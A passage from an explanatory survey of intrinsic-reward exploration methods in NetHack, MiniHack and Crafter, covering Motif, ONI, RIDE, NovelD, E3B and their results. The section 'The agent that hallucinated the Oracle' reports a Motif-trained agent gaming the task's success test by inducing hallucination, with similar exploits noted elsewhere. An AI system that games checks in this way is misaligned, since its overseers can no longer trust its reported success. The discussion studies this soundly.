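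Motif works in three phases. In the first, it collects messages from about 10,000 games played by agents at different stages of training. It then shows pairs of these messages to Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and asks which message is the better sign of progress. The model can choose either message or neither.

Next, Motif trains a small network, the reward model, to give each message m a number r(m) that fits these choices. The numbers translate into preferences through the formula

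P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If message a's value is 2 higher than message b's, the reward model predicts that Llama would prefer a to b about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the values to make Llama's actual choices as likely as possible. When Llama has no preference, training pushes the prediction towards 50%.

In the last phase, a PPO agent plays the game and receives

r_int = r(m) / N(m)³

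where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. Messages with values below the median earn nothing. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of what the first did, and the third a twenty-seventh. However often a message recurs, all its repeats together add only about 20% to the first payment. The agent can train on this reward alone or on a weighted sum of it and the task's own reward.

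The count makes Motif partly an episodic novelty bonus, and the method needs it. Without the count, the agent got stuck in endless loops of trying to pick up and use armor and weapons, which Llama's preferences encouraged but the agent's restricted action set did not allow.

The preferences are just as important. Klissarov and colleagues tested a version that gave every message the same value, so only the counts distinguished them, and it was not competitive with Motif. Rewarding new text is therefore not enough, even though messages leave out most of the clutter on the screen.

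### Motif against RND and the game's own reward

On the score task, agents trained only on Motif's reward got higher scores than agents trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both did better still. RND added little to the score, and so did E3B and NovelD (the later name of BeBold), two bonuses with an episodic component. Klissarov and colleagues tried a range of β values for each of these bonuses, so a badly chosen β is unlikely to explain why they helped so little.

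Motif's advantage was clearest on the harder staircase tasks, which give a reward only when the agent enters the third or fourth level. Agents trained on the task reward, with or without RND, never succeeded at these tasks, while Motif made substantial progress. On the simplest task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster, but RND eventually overtook it.

Part of Motif's advantage comes from the timing of its rewards. The reward model gives high values to messages such as "The door opens." and "You find a hidden passage." Motif therefore rewards the agent when it opens a door, whereas a novelty bonus would typically reward it for reaching whatever lies beyond, and the agent would have to work out that opening the door led there. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to a value function. Motif thus helps the agent both explore and learn which actions lead to reward, and the score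 comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The comparison with RND is also uneven because Llama had already learned about NetHack from the internet. The standard prompt added hints that it is good to gain points, kill monsters, collect gold and go deeper. Motif worked well without these hints but scored considerably higher with them. The 10,000 games also came from agents that had trained for a billion steps on the game score, so Motif benefited from a dense reward even in tasks that were supposed to have almost none.

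### ONI: learning the reward while playing

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for games collected in advance. Its system, ONI, sends messages from the agent's own games to a language model on a separate computer, which labels them while the agent keeps playing. ONI updates the reward as labels arrive, and the agent trains on the latest version.

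The language model can't keep up with the game. In a run of 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, it labeled about 810,000 messages, or roughly one for every 2,500 steps. ONI labels the newest messages first. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

- **Retrieval** stores whether the language model judged each message helpful. A helpful message earns 1, and an unhelpful or unlabeled one earns 0.
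- **Classification** trains a small network on the same labels, so it can also judge messages that the language model has not seen.
- **Ranking** compares pairs of messages, as Motif does, and can therefore give a major find more than a minor one.

Classification matched Motif on the score and the two harder staircase tasks, and did somewhat worse on the Oracle task. When agents trained on intrinsic reward alone, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress (experience level, dungeon level, gold and places explored). Retrieval came close to classification, but did much worse when Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, while classification held up. Ranking did not clearly improve on classification. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the tasks cover too little of the game for ranking's finer distinctions to matter, since the same few helpful messages keep appearing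 in the early levels.

A much cruder method rewarded messages whose words resembled those in a description of the goal, using simple word representations instead of a large language model's judgment. It did nearly as well as Motif and ONI on most tasks when combined with an episodic count, but failed completely without one. Much of the progress in the early game may therefore come from rewarding a sensible list of events, with little reward for repeats. However, when the goal was either to collect gold without killing monsters or to kill monsters without collecting gold, the cruder method produced nearly identical agents for both, while ONI produced agents that behaved differently.

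The size of the language model also mattered less than it first appeared. Klissarov and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models led to higher success rates at reaching the third level. But when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions did about equally well on the score and Oracle tasks.

### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

Motif succeeded in about 30% of games on the Oracle task, where earlier agents without human demonstrations had made no meaningful progress. But Klissarov and colleagues watched the games and saw that the agent almost never left the first level, where the Oracle never appears.

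The agent had found a flaw in the success test. NLE ends the task when a character near the hero appears to be the Oracle, and in NetHack a hallucinating hero sees monsters as other characters. The agent survived on the first level, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed close to another monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the hero lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and NLE recorded a success.

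Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover this trick. Motif's reward probably helped by teaching the agent to survive and fight. Its highly rated messages also included offers to eat a corpse, which may have led the agent to try eating the mold. The more capable agent tried more things and found one that satisfied the test, although nothing in Motif's reward was aimed at the flaw.

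Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition, because neither Motif's reward nor the task reward caused this behavior separately. But the task reward was already flawed before the two were combined, because agents could receive it when something merely looked like the Oracle. The agents of 2020 were too weak to exploit this, and their near-zero success rate made the task look hard and hid the flaw in the test.

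With a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues also repeated the original experiment, counting only heroes who weren't hallucinating, and Motif still succeeded, but less often. So Motif can help an agent find the Oracle, but the original 30% doesn't measure how well. Zheng and colleagues knew about the flaw but kept the original test, so ONI's success rates on it are equally hard to interpret.

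A stronger exploration method needs a stricter test of success, because it can find loopholes as well as solutions. Go-Explore similarly found the treasure-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Here, the problem didn't show up in the success rate, and it was only possible to see what the agent was doing by watching the games.

### Why the score misleads

NetHack's score rises when the hero kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon. The score is a reasonable guide to progress early in the game, but it has little to do with winning. Küttler and colleagues note that some experts win while keeping their score as low as possible. Winning scores on one public server ranged from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions.

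The score can also encourage bad play. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on it rushed down to deeper levels before they were strong enough to survive there. These agents killed their pets in 99% of games, because the kill earns points and a surviving pet may later kill monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed their pets in 33% of games. In an extreme case, *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (Thacker, 2026) describes reaching the top of a public leaderboard by exploiting a software bug.

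Researchers have nevertheless used the score for most comparisons. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus) reports that hand-written bots had more than four times the median score of neural agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition between programs. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in ability, but smaller gaps may only mean that one agent is better at collecting points.

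BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, measures progress instead. As BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* explains, a hero starts at 0% on dungeon level 1 and experience level 1, and winning counts as 100%. In between, the game's result is

progress = the higher of (progress by dungeon level, progress by experience level)

Gold doesn't count under this measure, and farming points helps only if it raises the hero's experience level. An expert who wins with a tiny score still gets 100%. But because only the higher figure counts, an agent can do well by rushing downstairs with a weak hero. The measure also gives no credit for the equipment or knowledge a hero needs later in the game. In early tests, the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

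### The wins of 2026

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) believes this was the first recorded win by an agent based on a language model. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, and took 37,140 turns. It won on its third attempt and had come close on its first.

Astra played through a terminal on a public server, so it couldn't load an earlier position when something went wrong. But it had a lot of other help. It could consult references, including NetHack's source code. It also wrote its own harness, the software that connects a language model to a game, with no code from Kenny. The harness included small programs for tedious tasks, a way to send several actions at once, and files for notes.

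Antithesis, a software-testing company, treated the game as a search problem. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reported in November that the company's system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. A seed is the number from which the game generates its random events. When the search succeeds, the median time is under two minutes. The paper describes earlier wins by bots and language models as narrow, relying on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters.

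The system can run a program so that the same inputs always produce the same result. This lets a search go back to an earlier point in a game and try something else, much as Go-Explore does with saved states, so death slows the search but doesn't end it. A person or an AI agent guides the search by describing part of a strategy, and the system searches for actions that complete it. Ryan and colleagues attribute the fast wins to giving this tool to capable AI agents.

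Neither result meets the standard that Küttler and colleagues set in 2020, which was ten wins in a row with random characters. Astra won one game in three with a favorable character. Antithesis can win far more often, but it does so by going back to earlier positions, which NLE's rules forbid during a test. A winning path also works only for its own seed, so a new dungeon requires a new search. Küttler and colleagues had thought NetHack's random dungeons ruled out methods like Go-Explore. Their objection applies to an agent that gets one attempt at an unknown dungeon, but not to a search that can replay the same dungeon any number of times.

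The wins also don't show what intrinsic rewards can do in NetHack. Astra could look up facts such as that a mirror works on Medusa, while an intrinsic reward is meant for an agent that has to discover them by trial and error. Wilson, Antithesis's co-founder, writes that the company learned from NetHack why AI needs curiosity rewards to tackle such a problem. But the 80% figure comes from a search with strategic guidance, so it doesn't measure how much a curiosity reward would add. The search doesn't train an agent that could play a new dungeon by itself, either. In Küttler and colleagues' experiments, even the best-scoring games, with or without RND, ended by level 12.

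## MiniHack: small tasks that compare episodic and lifetime novelty

NetHack combines so many difficulties that researchers can rarely tell from a low score which one stopped the agent. MiniHack lets them build small tasks from the same game and change one feature at a time, such as whether every episode has a new map. Experiments on these tasks showed that lifetime novelty often fails when the map changes every episode, while episodic novelty can still work. They also showed that the success of both depends heavily on which part of the screen the agent counts.

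### Building a task from NetHack's parts

*MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) presents a system built on the language that NetHack's developers use to describe levels. A few lines can create a maze, a river of lava or a monster in a fixed or random place. Researchers can also limit the agent's actions and choose which events earn a reward. In one example, an apple lies at the centre of a labyrinth next to a sleeping Minotaur, which can kill the agent instantly. The agent must find a wand of death, zap the Minotaur and eat the apple.

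MiniHack has 44 navigation tasks, in which the agent must reach a goal, and a set of skill tasks, in which it must use objects and can choose among 75 actions. Samvelyan and colleagues also copied tasks from MiniGrid, an older set of simple grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. In MiniGrid's MultiRoom task, the agent crosses a chain of rooms and gets no reward until it reaches the goal. The MiniHack version can add monsters, lock the doors or replace the walls with deadly lava.

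Changing one feature of a MiniHack task at a time shows what stops an agent. Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with and without an intrinsic reward, using IMPALA, a standard learner that collects experience from many copies of a game. With four rooms, the agents made progress on the plain task and on the one with monsters, but locked doors or lava stopped all of them. Every method solved the small version of a task that requires a key, but none solved the large version.

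### New maps defeat lifetime counts

In a 2023 study, Henaff and colleagues used MiniHack to vary only the number of maps. Their agents had to cross six rooms with lava walls, and touching a wall ended the episode. One agent received a lifetime bonus of 1/√N, where N was the number of times it had visited its map position in all of training. Another received an episodic bonus of 1 the first time it visited a position in each episode. Without a bonus, agents earned almost nothing. The table gives average rewards over five runs, where 1 is roughly a perfect result.

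| Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifetime bonus fails because visits to a square on old maps use up the bonus for the same square on a new one. It also failed when Henaff and colleagues added locked doors or monsters. With monsters, the lifetime agent's reward fell from 0.99 on one map to zero on new maps, while the episodic agent's stayed at about 0.75.

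Performance also suffers with bonuses that don't count positions. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) trained agents without extrinsic reward in ten-room MiniGrid mazes and recorded the furthest room each reached.

| Bonus | Same maze every episode | New maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10 | 10 |
| Visit counts | 9 | 4 |
| RND | 9 | 3 |
| ICM | 6 | 2 |

New maps also make learning harder whatever the bonus, so the bonus is not always the cause of poor results on them. In another MiniGrid task, Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that even IMPALA without a bonus succeeded when the maze stayed the same. An agent in a fixed maze can memorize a route instead of learning a policy that works in places it has never seen.

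### RIDE: a reward for changing things

RIDE (Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration) pays the agent for actions that change its surroundings. It learns features φ with inverse and forward models, as ICM does, but rewards the distance between two successive states instead of the prediction error:

r_int = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N_ep(sₜ₊₁)

N_ep is the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. Without it, the agent could collect the full reward repeatedly by moving back and forth between two very different states.

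In a seven-room maze, RIDE gave an average intrinsic reward of 0.049 for opening a door, about seven times its reward for turning (0.007) and nearly three times its reward for stepping forward (0.018). RND gave about 0.003 for each of these actions and ICM about 0.005, so neither singled out doors. RIDE solved MiniGrid tasks on which the other methods Raileanu and Rocktäschel tried had earned no task reward after 100 million frames.

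RIDE's reward also lasts longer. In a 12-room task, the rewards from counts, RND and ICM fell to very low values early in training, while RIDE's was still higher after 100 million frames. RIDE rewards a change even when the agent can predict it perfectly. This keeps the bonus from vanishing, but it could distract the agent permanently, because opening a door still earns a reward after the agent has learned to predict the result.

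Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE against noise with a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a certain action. ICM's performance dropped and the counting agent learned more slowly, but RIDE still did well. But this is a mild version of the noisy-TV problem because the ball has only a few possible colours. The agent soon runs out of new ones, and the episodic count then reduces the reward.

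### BeBold and NovelD: a reward for crossing the frontier

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, reward the agent for stepping from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

r_int = max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

but only if this is the first visit to s′ in the current episode. N is a lifetime count. If the agent has visited s 100 times and is now entering s′ for the second time, it gets 1/2 − 1/100 = 0.49. Moving between two equally familiar states pays nothing, and so does returning to a more familiar one. In practice, BeBold replaces 1/N with RND's prediction error, because exact counts rarely repeat. It keeps exact counts for the first-visit rule.

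The difference in novelty is meant to prevent detachment. A plain count bonus rewards the agent for every unfamiliar square along a corridor, so a long corridor can attract it until the bonus there runs out. BeBold gives most of its reward at the frontier, so a corridor's length matters less. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four corridors leading from one starting point and no extrinsic reward. They used BeBold without its cut-off at zero. The table shows average visits to each corridor over four runs.

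| Bonus | 40 squares | 10 squares | 30 squares | 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 66,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 |
| RND | 200 | 70,000 | 200 | 26,000 |
| BeBold with exact counts | 26,000 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 29,000 |

In a fixed seven-room maze, BeBold reached every room within 5 million steps, while RND was still stuck in the fifth room after nearly 10 million.

BeBold solved all 12 of the hardest MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps. RIDE solved six and RND two. Both parts of the bonus seem to matter on these tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added the first-visit rule to RND, it solved two tasks it had failed without the rule, but it still failed on two harder ones.

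Some baseline results vary between papers. Raileanu and Rocktäschel reported that IMPALA without a bonus learned none of their MiniGrid tasks. Zhang and colleagues followed the same training procedure but found that IMPALA without a bonus solved one of those tasks, a small maze with a key, and performed as well on it as RIDE. A baseline's failure in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a task requires a bonus.

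BeBold also beat IMPALA and RND on six small NetHack tasks, with the largest gain on reaching the stairs with the hero's pet. No agent found the Oracle. Zhang and colleagues could not get RIDE to work on NetHack, and RIDE's developers confirmed that it didn't. In first runs on Montezuma's Revenge, BeBold reached about 10,000 points after two billion frames, compared with the roughly 6,700 that Zhang and colleagues cite for RND. They acknowledge that BeBold can still be vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, because random changes also make one state look newer than the last.

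*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) explains that NovelD, the later version of BeBold, multiplies the old state's novelty by a factor α before subtracting it from the new state's. When α is below 1, the bonus can also reward moves between two equally unfamiliar states. If each state has an RND error of 0.4, BeBold gives no bonus. NovelD gives 0.2 with α at 0.5, a common setting on MiniGrid. With α at 0.1, the setting that later MiniHack experiments used, it gives 0.36, almost as much as RND would. NovelD's results on MiniHack are therefore weak evidence about the effect of rewarding only the frontier.

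### A clock makes every state new

RIDE and NovelD both include an episodic count, which their designers added to stop agents from going back and forth. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed the count from both methods and from AGAC, which rewards an agent for acting differently from a network that imitates it. The agents then failed to learn or learned much more slowly on the MiniGrid tasks tested.

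Exact counts work on MiniGrid because its observations contain little besides the objects that matter. MiniHack's observations include NetHack's turn counter, so almost none of them repeat and the episodic count is nearly always 1. RIDE then divides its reward by 1, and NovelD's first-visit rule excludes almost no observations. Standard NovelD failed on 14 of 16 MiniHack tasks.

This happens even if the agent ignores the clock. Similarly, a household robot's camera might record a clock, a television or trees moving outside the window, any of which would make every image unique.

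### Choosing what to count

One solution is to count only part of the observation. Henaff and colleagues tested NovelD with counts of the agent's position, the message or the map image. They divided the 16 tasks into nine navigation tasks and seven skill tasks.

Counting positions worked extremely well for navigation, where visiting many places is nearly the same as making progress, but it failed on every skill task. An agent that needs to freeze lava with a wand has to pick up the wand, zap it and choose a direction, and most of these actions don't change its position.

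Counting messages had the opposite effect. When the agent steps onto the wand, picks it up and starts to zap it, each action produces a new message and therefore a reward. But the agent failed on most navigation tasks, because walking rarely produces a message. Opening a door in MultiRoom does produce one, and when Henaff and colleagues opened all the doors in advance, which should make the task easier, the message-counting agent could fail completely.

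Counting map images worked on the six-room lava task when the doors were open but not when the agent had to open them. An open door has a different symbol from a closed one, so opening a door changes the image of the whole map. Every square the agent has already visited then counts as new again, and the bonus encourages it to revisit them instead of continuing to the next room.

Choosing the right part of the screen to count gives the agent a hint about the task. Counting positions steers it toward new places, while counting messages steers it toward handling objects. On a benchmark, researchers can try both and keep the better one, which fits the method to the benchmark even when the learning algorithm stays the same. For a new task, they may not know which to choose.

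Several papers use hand-picked position counts, including Samvelyan and colleagues' tests of RIDE on MiniHack and *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*. Researchers also fit the bonus weight to the task. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) tuned NovelD separately for three groups of MiniGrid tasks. Without episodic counts, the best weight was 0.01 for MultiRoom and 0.001 for mazes with blocked doors.

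### E3B: a count that works with features

E3B (Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses) replaces exact episodic counts with a measure that treats similar states as partial repeats. It starts from a way of writing ordinary counts with vectors. Suppose each state's feature vector φ has a 1 in that state's own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Then the matrix φφᵀ has a single 1 on its diagonal, and adding these matrices over an episode puts the number of visits to each state on the diagonal.

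The inverse of that matrix has 1/N_ep on the diagonal for each visited state, and φᵀC⁻¹φ reads off the entry for the current state. E3B uses the same formula with learned features, which can take any values:

b(sₜ) = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ)

C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The sum covers all earlier states in the episode. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes C invertible before the agent has seen anything. Henaff and colleagues set λ to 0.1 on MiniHack, and values from 0.01 to 1 worked about equally well.

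Suppose the features have two dimensions and the episode's first state is (1, 0). At that point C has 0.1 in both diagonal places, so the bonus is 1/0.1 = 10. Adding the state to C gives

C = [1.1, 0; 0, 0.1]  and  C⁻¹ = [1/1.1, 0; 0, 1/0.1]

For a next state (x, y), the bonus is therefore x²/1.1 + y²/0.1.

| Next state | Bonus |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), an exact repeat | 0.91 |
| (1, 0.05), a repeat with a small change | 0.93 |
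| (0.6, 0.8), partly new | 6.73 |
| (0, 1), a new direction | 10 |

An exact count would treat the second state as completely new, while E3B gives it only a slightly larger bonus than the repeat. After ten visits to (1, 0), another visit would get a bonus of only 1/10.1, or about 0.1, while a state in the unexplored direction would still get 10. The name refers to the ellipse that C describes around the features seen so far. The bonus grows as a new state moves outside this ellipse.

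With hundreds of features, computing the inverse from scratch at every step would be slow, so E3B updates the old inverse by subtracting uuᵀ/(1 + b), where u = C⁻¹φ. In the example, this reduces the first entry from 10 to 10 − 100/11 = 0.91, which matches the result of computing the inverse directly. Henaff and colleagues measured roughly a threefold speedup.

The formula helps with the clock only if the features don't encode the time, because a feature that changed greatly with each turn would still produce a large bonus. E3B learns its features with an inverse model like ICM's, which predicts the agent's actions, and encoding the time would do little to improve those predictions.

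### E3B's results on MiniHack

Henaff and colleagues compared E3B with IMPALA alone, ICM, RND, RIDE and the four versions of NovelD, training each for 50 million steps. E3B performed best overall on the 16 tasks by a clear margin. It did well on both navigation and skill tasks using the same settings and the whole observation. The position and message versions of NovelD matched it only on the kind of task that suited them.

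E3B did much worse when its features came from a random network or the policy network, or when C covered the agent's whole lifetime instead of one episode. Its success therefore depended on the inverse model and the episodic reset as well as the elliptical formula.

But the tasks still needed some adjustment by hand. The skill tasks normally allow 78 actions in this version of MiniHack, and no method made progress with the full set. Many useless actions produce a message. For example, trying to pay when there is no shopkeeper produces one, and fighting nobody produces "You attack thin air." Agents with message counts learned to collect these messages instead of exploring, and E3B agents behaved similarly.

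The inverse model probably makes E3B vulnerable to this. A message about a missing shopkeeper reveals that the agent tried to pay, so encoding the message helps the model predict the agent's action. ICM has the same problem when an agent holds the remote control of a noisy TV. Henaff and colleagues avoided the problem by removing actions that the tasks didn't need. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend comparing methods only when they use the same actions, so E3B's scores on the modified tasks don't show how well it would do on the original ones.

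### Shared structure decides which novelty helps

Lifetime novelty can work better than episodic novelty even when the map changes every episode. In their 2023 study, Henaff and colleagues also tested bonuses based on message counts. In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, with a new map every episode, agents earned a reward of 0.97 with the lifetime bonus and 0.89 with the episodic one. In the six-room lava task, where agents using lifetime position counts had earned nothing on new maps, agents earned 0.99 with lifetime message counts and 0.59 with episodic message counts.

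A message means much the same on every map. "The door opens!" is a sign of progress wherever the door is, while a position that held the goal on one map may be a wall on the next. A lifetime bonus leads the agent to seek out one kind of message after another until it finds the useful ones, and what it learns applies to later maps. But if the useful feature changes from map to map, the agent may already have used up the bonus for the feature it now needs.

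Henaff and colleagues made this precise by giving each feature value z, such as a position or message, a score on each map. The score is the return that a perfect player could expect from the worst reachable state with that feature value. They compared maps by the cosine similarity of these scores, which is 1 when the scores follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they have little in common.

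| Task and feature | Number of maps | Similarity | Reward with lifetime bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rooms, positions | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Six rooms, positions | 3 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Six rooms, positions | 5 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Six rooms, positions | 10 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Six rooms, positions | Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Six rooms, messages | Unlimited | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Key and door, messages | Unlimited | 0.99 | 0.97 |

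The pattern is clear, but it comes from only two kinds of task. The measure also requires the value of a perfect policy, which researchers don't know for an unsolved game. It is more useful for explaining these results than for predicting new ones, although a rough guess about what maps share could still help someone choose a bonus.

Episodic novelty works best when each episode is long enough for the agent to reach the valuable features. On a single fixed map with several dead-end corridors, agents with the lifetime bonus earned 0.96, while agents with the episodic bonus averaged only 0.10, with large differences between runs.

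### Multiplying works better than adding

Combining the two bonuses is an obvious choice when nobody knows how much the maps share. Henaff and colleagues first multiplied the simple count bonuses, which gave a reward of 1/√N on the first visit in an episode and nothing afterwards. This combination scored 0.83 with positions on new six-room maps, 0.91 in the fixed corridors, and 0.97 and 0.99 on the two message tasks. It did well in all four settings, while each separate bonus did badly in at least one.

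They then combined E3B with lifetime bonuses on the same 16 MiniHack tasks. Multiplying E3B by RND or NovelD improved the median result over E3B alone by a large and statistically significant margin. Adding any of the lifetime bonuses to E3B instead made no meaningful difference, even after they tuned the bonus's weight.

The likely reason is that the lifetime bonus shrinks during training, while the episodic one resets each episode. Suppose two states both have an episodic bonus of 1, but their lifetime bonuses have fallen to 0.01 and 0.04. Their sums are 1.01 and 1.04, so the agent has little reason to prefer the less familiar state. Their products are 0.01 and 0.04, a fourfold difference. Henaff and colleagues also divided the bonus by its running standard deviation, which kept the products from becoming too small to affect learning.

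Henaff and colleagues also combined Never Give Up's nearest-neighbour episodic bonus with NovelD on MiniHack, but this combination did much worse than the versions with E3B. They suggest that a single large but irrelevant feature can dominate the distance between two states, whereas E3B rescales each direction according to how much it has varied.

The choice of bonus matters less in some other settings. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics with a bonus for unusual correct answers. The average test score was 48.1 with an elliptical bonus, 47.4 with a nearest-neighbour bonus and 48.9 with RND. All three were lifetime bonuses, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of resetting the bonus each episode.

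### Houses, Doom and Montezuma's Revenge

Henaff and colleagues used Habitat, a realistic simulator of indoor spaces, to test whether the pattern holds for camera images. They trained agents without extrinsic reward in hundreds of scanned buildings, then measured how much of an unfamiliar building each agent saw. E3B did well, while ICM and RND did poorly. Multiplying E3B by RND worked better than the lifetime bonuses but worse than E3B alone.

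On Montezuma's Revenge, where the map never changes, RND did well and E3B poorly. Multiplying the two bonuses did nearly as well as RND alone. The product is therefore safer for an unknown task, but it can do somewhat worse than a single bonus when one kind of novelty clearly suits the task. Both experiments used only three runs per method. E3B worked best on Montezuma's Revenge with features from a fixed random network, which had hurt it on MiniHack, so the best features may also depend on the game.

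Episodic novelty can work even when the map is fixed. In 2022, Henaff and colleagues tested E3B on navigation tasks in the shooting game Doom, where the map was the same in every episode. E3B solved both sparse-reward tasks, as did ICM and RIDE. The agent may have had enough time to explore the important places in one episode. Montezuma's Revenge is much longer, and an agent often has to build on what it found in earlier games.

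### Newer tests

*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) compared newer bonuses on eight hard MiniGrid tasks. RND was almost useless and Never Give Up did poorly, while NovelD did quite well and E3B reasonably well. The paper's own method, ETD, learned fastest. It measures novelty by how many steps separate the current state from earlier ones in the episode, rather than by how similar their features are. The results support episodic novelty on new maps, but reaching distant places is usually useful in these tasks.

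Hou and colleagues point out that bonuses based on similarity can still reward noise early in an episode. Until the agent has seen a varied set of states, it has little to compare a random image with, so the image looks new. An episodic reset could repeat this problem in every episode, although the agent's learned features may reduce it.

Another problem is that agents often see only part of a map. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* notes that E3B behaves much like an episodic position count in simple navigation tasks. It also notes that both E3B and NovelD compute novelty from the current observation alone. A new room that looks like an earlier one can therefore count as familiar, as in Pitfall. The agent's policy may have a memory that distinguishes the rooms, but these bonuses don't use it.

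## Crafter and Craftax: measuring what a curious agent achieves

Most MiniHack tasks have a single goal, so a result shows whether a curious agent reached it but not what else the agent learned to do. Crafter records which of 22 achievements a player unlocks. In early tests, agents trained on novelty alone rarely got as far as making a tool. Craftax, a larger and faster game based on Crafter, rewards agents for each achievement, and adding the standard intrinsic bonuses did not improve their performance.

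### Staying alive and making tools

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) presented Crafter as a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees an area nine squares wide and seven high, with icons underneath for health, supplies and tools. The 17 actions include moving, sleeping, placing a table and making a stone sword. An action has no effect if the player lacks the materials for it.

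The player also has to survive. Food, water and rest run down over time, and the player loses health once any reaches zero. Zombies roam the grassland, especially at night, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. The episode ends when health runs out or after 10,000 steps. Hafner points out that in many earlier test games a player can survive by doing nothing, which lets an agent satisfy an intrinsic reward in useless ways.

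Some achievements, such as drinking water, need no preparation, while others require a long chain of earlier steps. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which is made from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wood pickaxe. To eat a plant, the player must plant a sapling and come back hundreds of steps later.

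An agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered. Hafner set up one benchmark with this extrinsic reward and one without it. In both, agents can train for a million steps and are evaluated by their achievements.

### A score that favors breadth

The Crafter score starts from the success rate sᵢ, the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i at least once. It then combines the 22 rates:

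S = exp( (1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

A specialist that unlocks the same five achievements in every episode and no others has a sum of 5 × ln 101 ≈ 23.1 and a score of about 1.9%. A generalist that unlocks 20 achievements, each in a quarter of its episodes, also averages five per episode. Its sum is 20 × ln 26 ≈ 65.2, and its score is about 18.3%, almost ten times as high. The ordinary average of the success rates would be 22.7% for both agents.

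Because of the logarithm, early progress on a hard achievement counts for more than perfecting an easy one. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds 0.69 to the sum, while going from 90% to 95% for wood adds only 0.05. Hafner argues that this suits curious agents, which may try something a few times and then move on. But agents with extrinsic reward train on points, not on this score, so return and score can rank agents differently. Rainbow ended training with a higher return than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but a lower score.

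### Novelty without competence

The original tests included two agents without extrinsic reward, one using RND and the other Plan2Explore. Plan2Explore learns a model of the game and plans towards imagined situations from which it expects to learn the most. Among the agents with extrinsic reward, DreamerV2 also learns a model and uses it to train its policy. The table gives the scores and some of the success rates, averaged over ten runs for each learning agent.

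| Player | Extrinsic reward | Score | Drink water | Wake up after sleeping | Place table | Make wood pickaxe | Collect stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | No | 1.6% | 9.3% | 93.6% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| RND | No | 2.0% | 52.1% | 7.8% | 16.7% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Plan2Explore | No | 2.1% | 48.7% | 47.8% | 16.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Rainbow | Yes | 4.3% | 24.0% | 93.3% | 52.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
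| PPO | Yes | 4.6% | 30.3% | 92.5% | 66.1% | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | 10.0% | 80.0% | 92.8% | 85.7% | 59.6% | 42.7% |
| Human experts | – | 50.5% | 92.0% | 73.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

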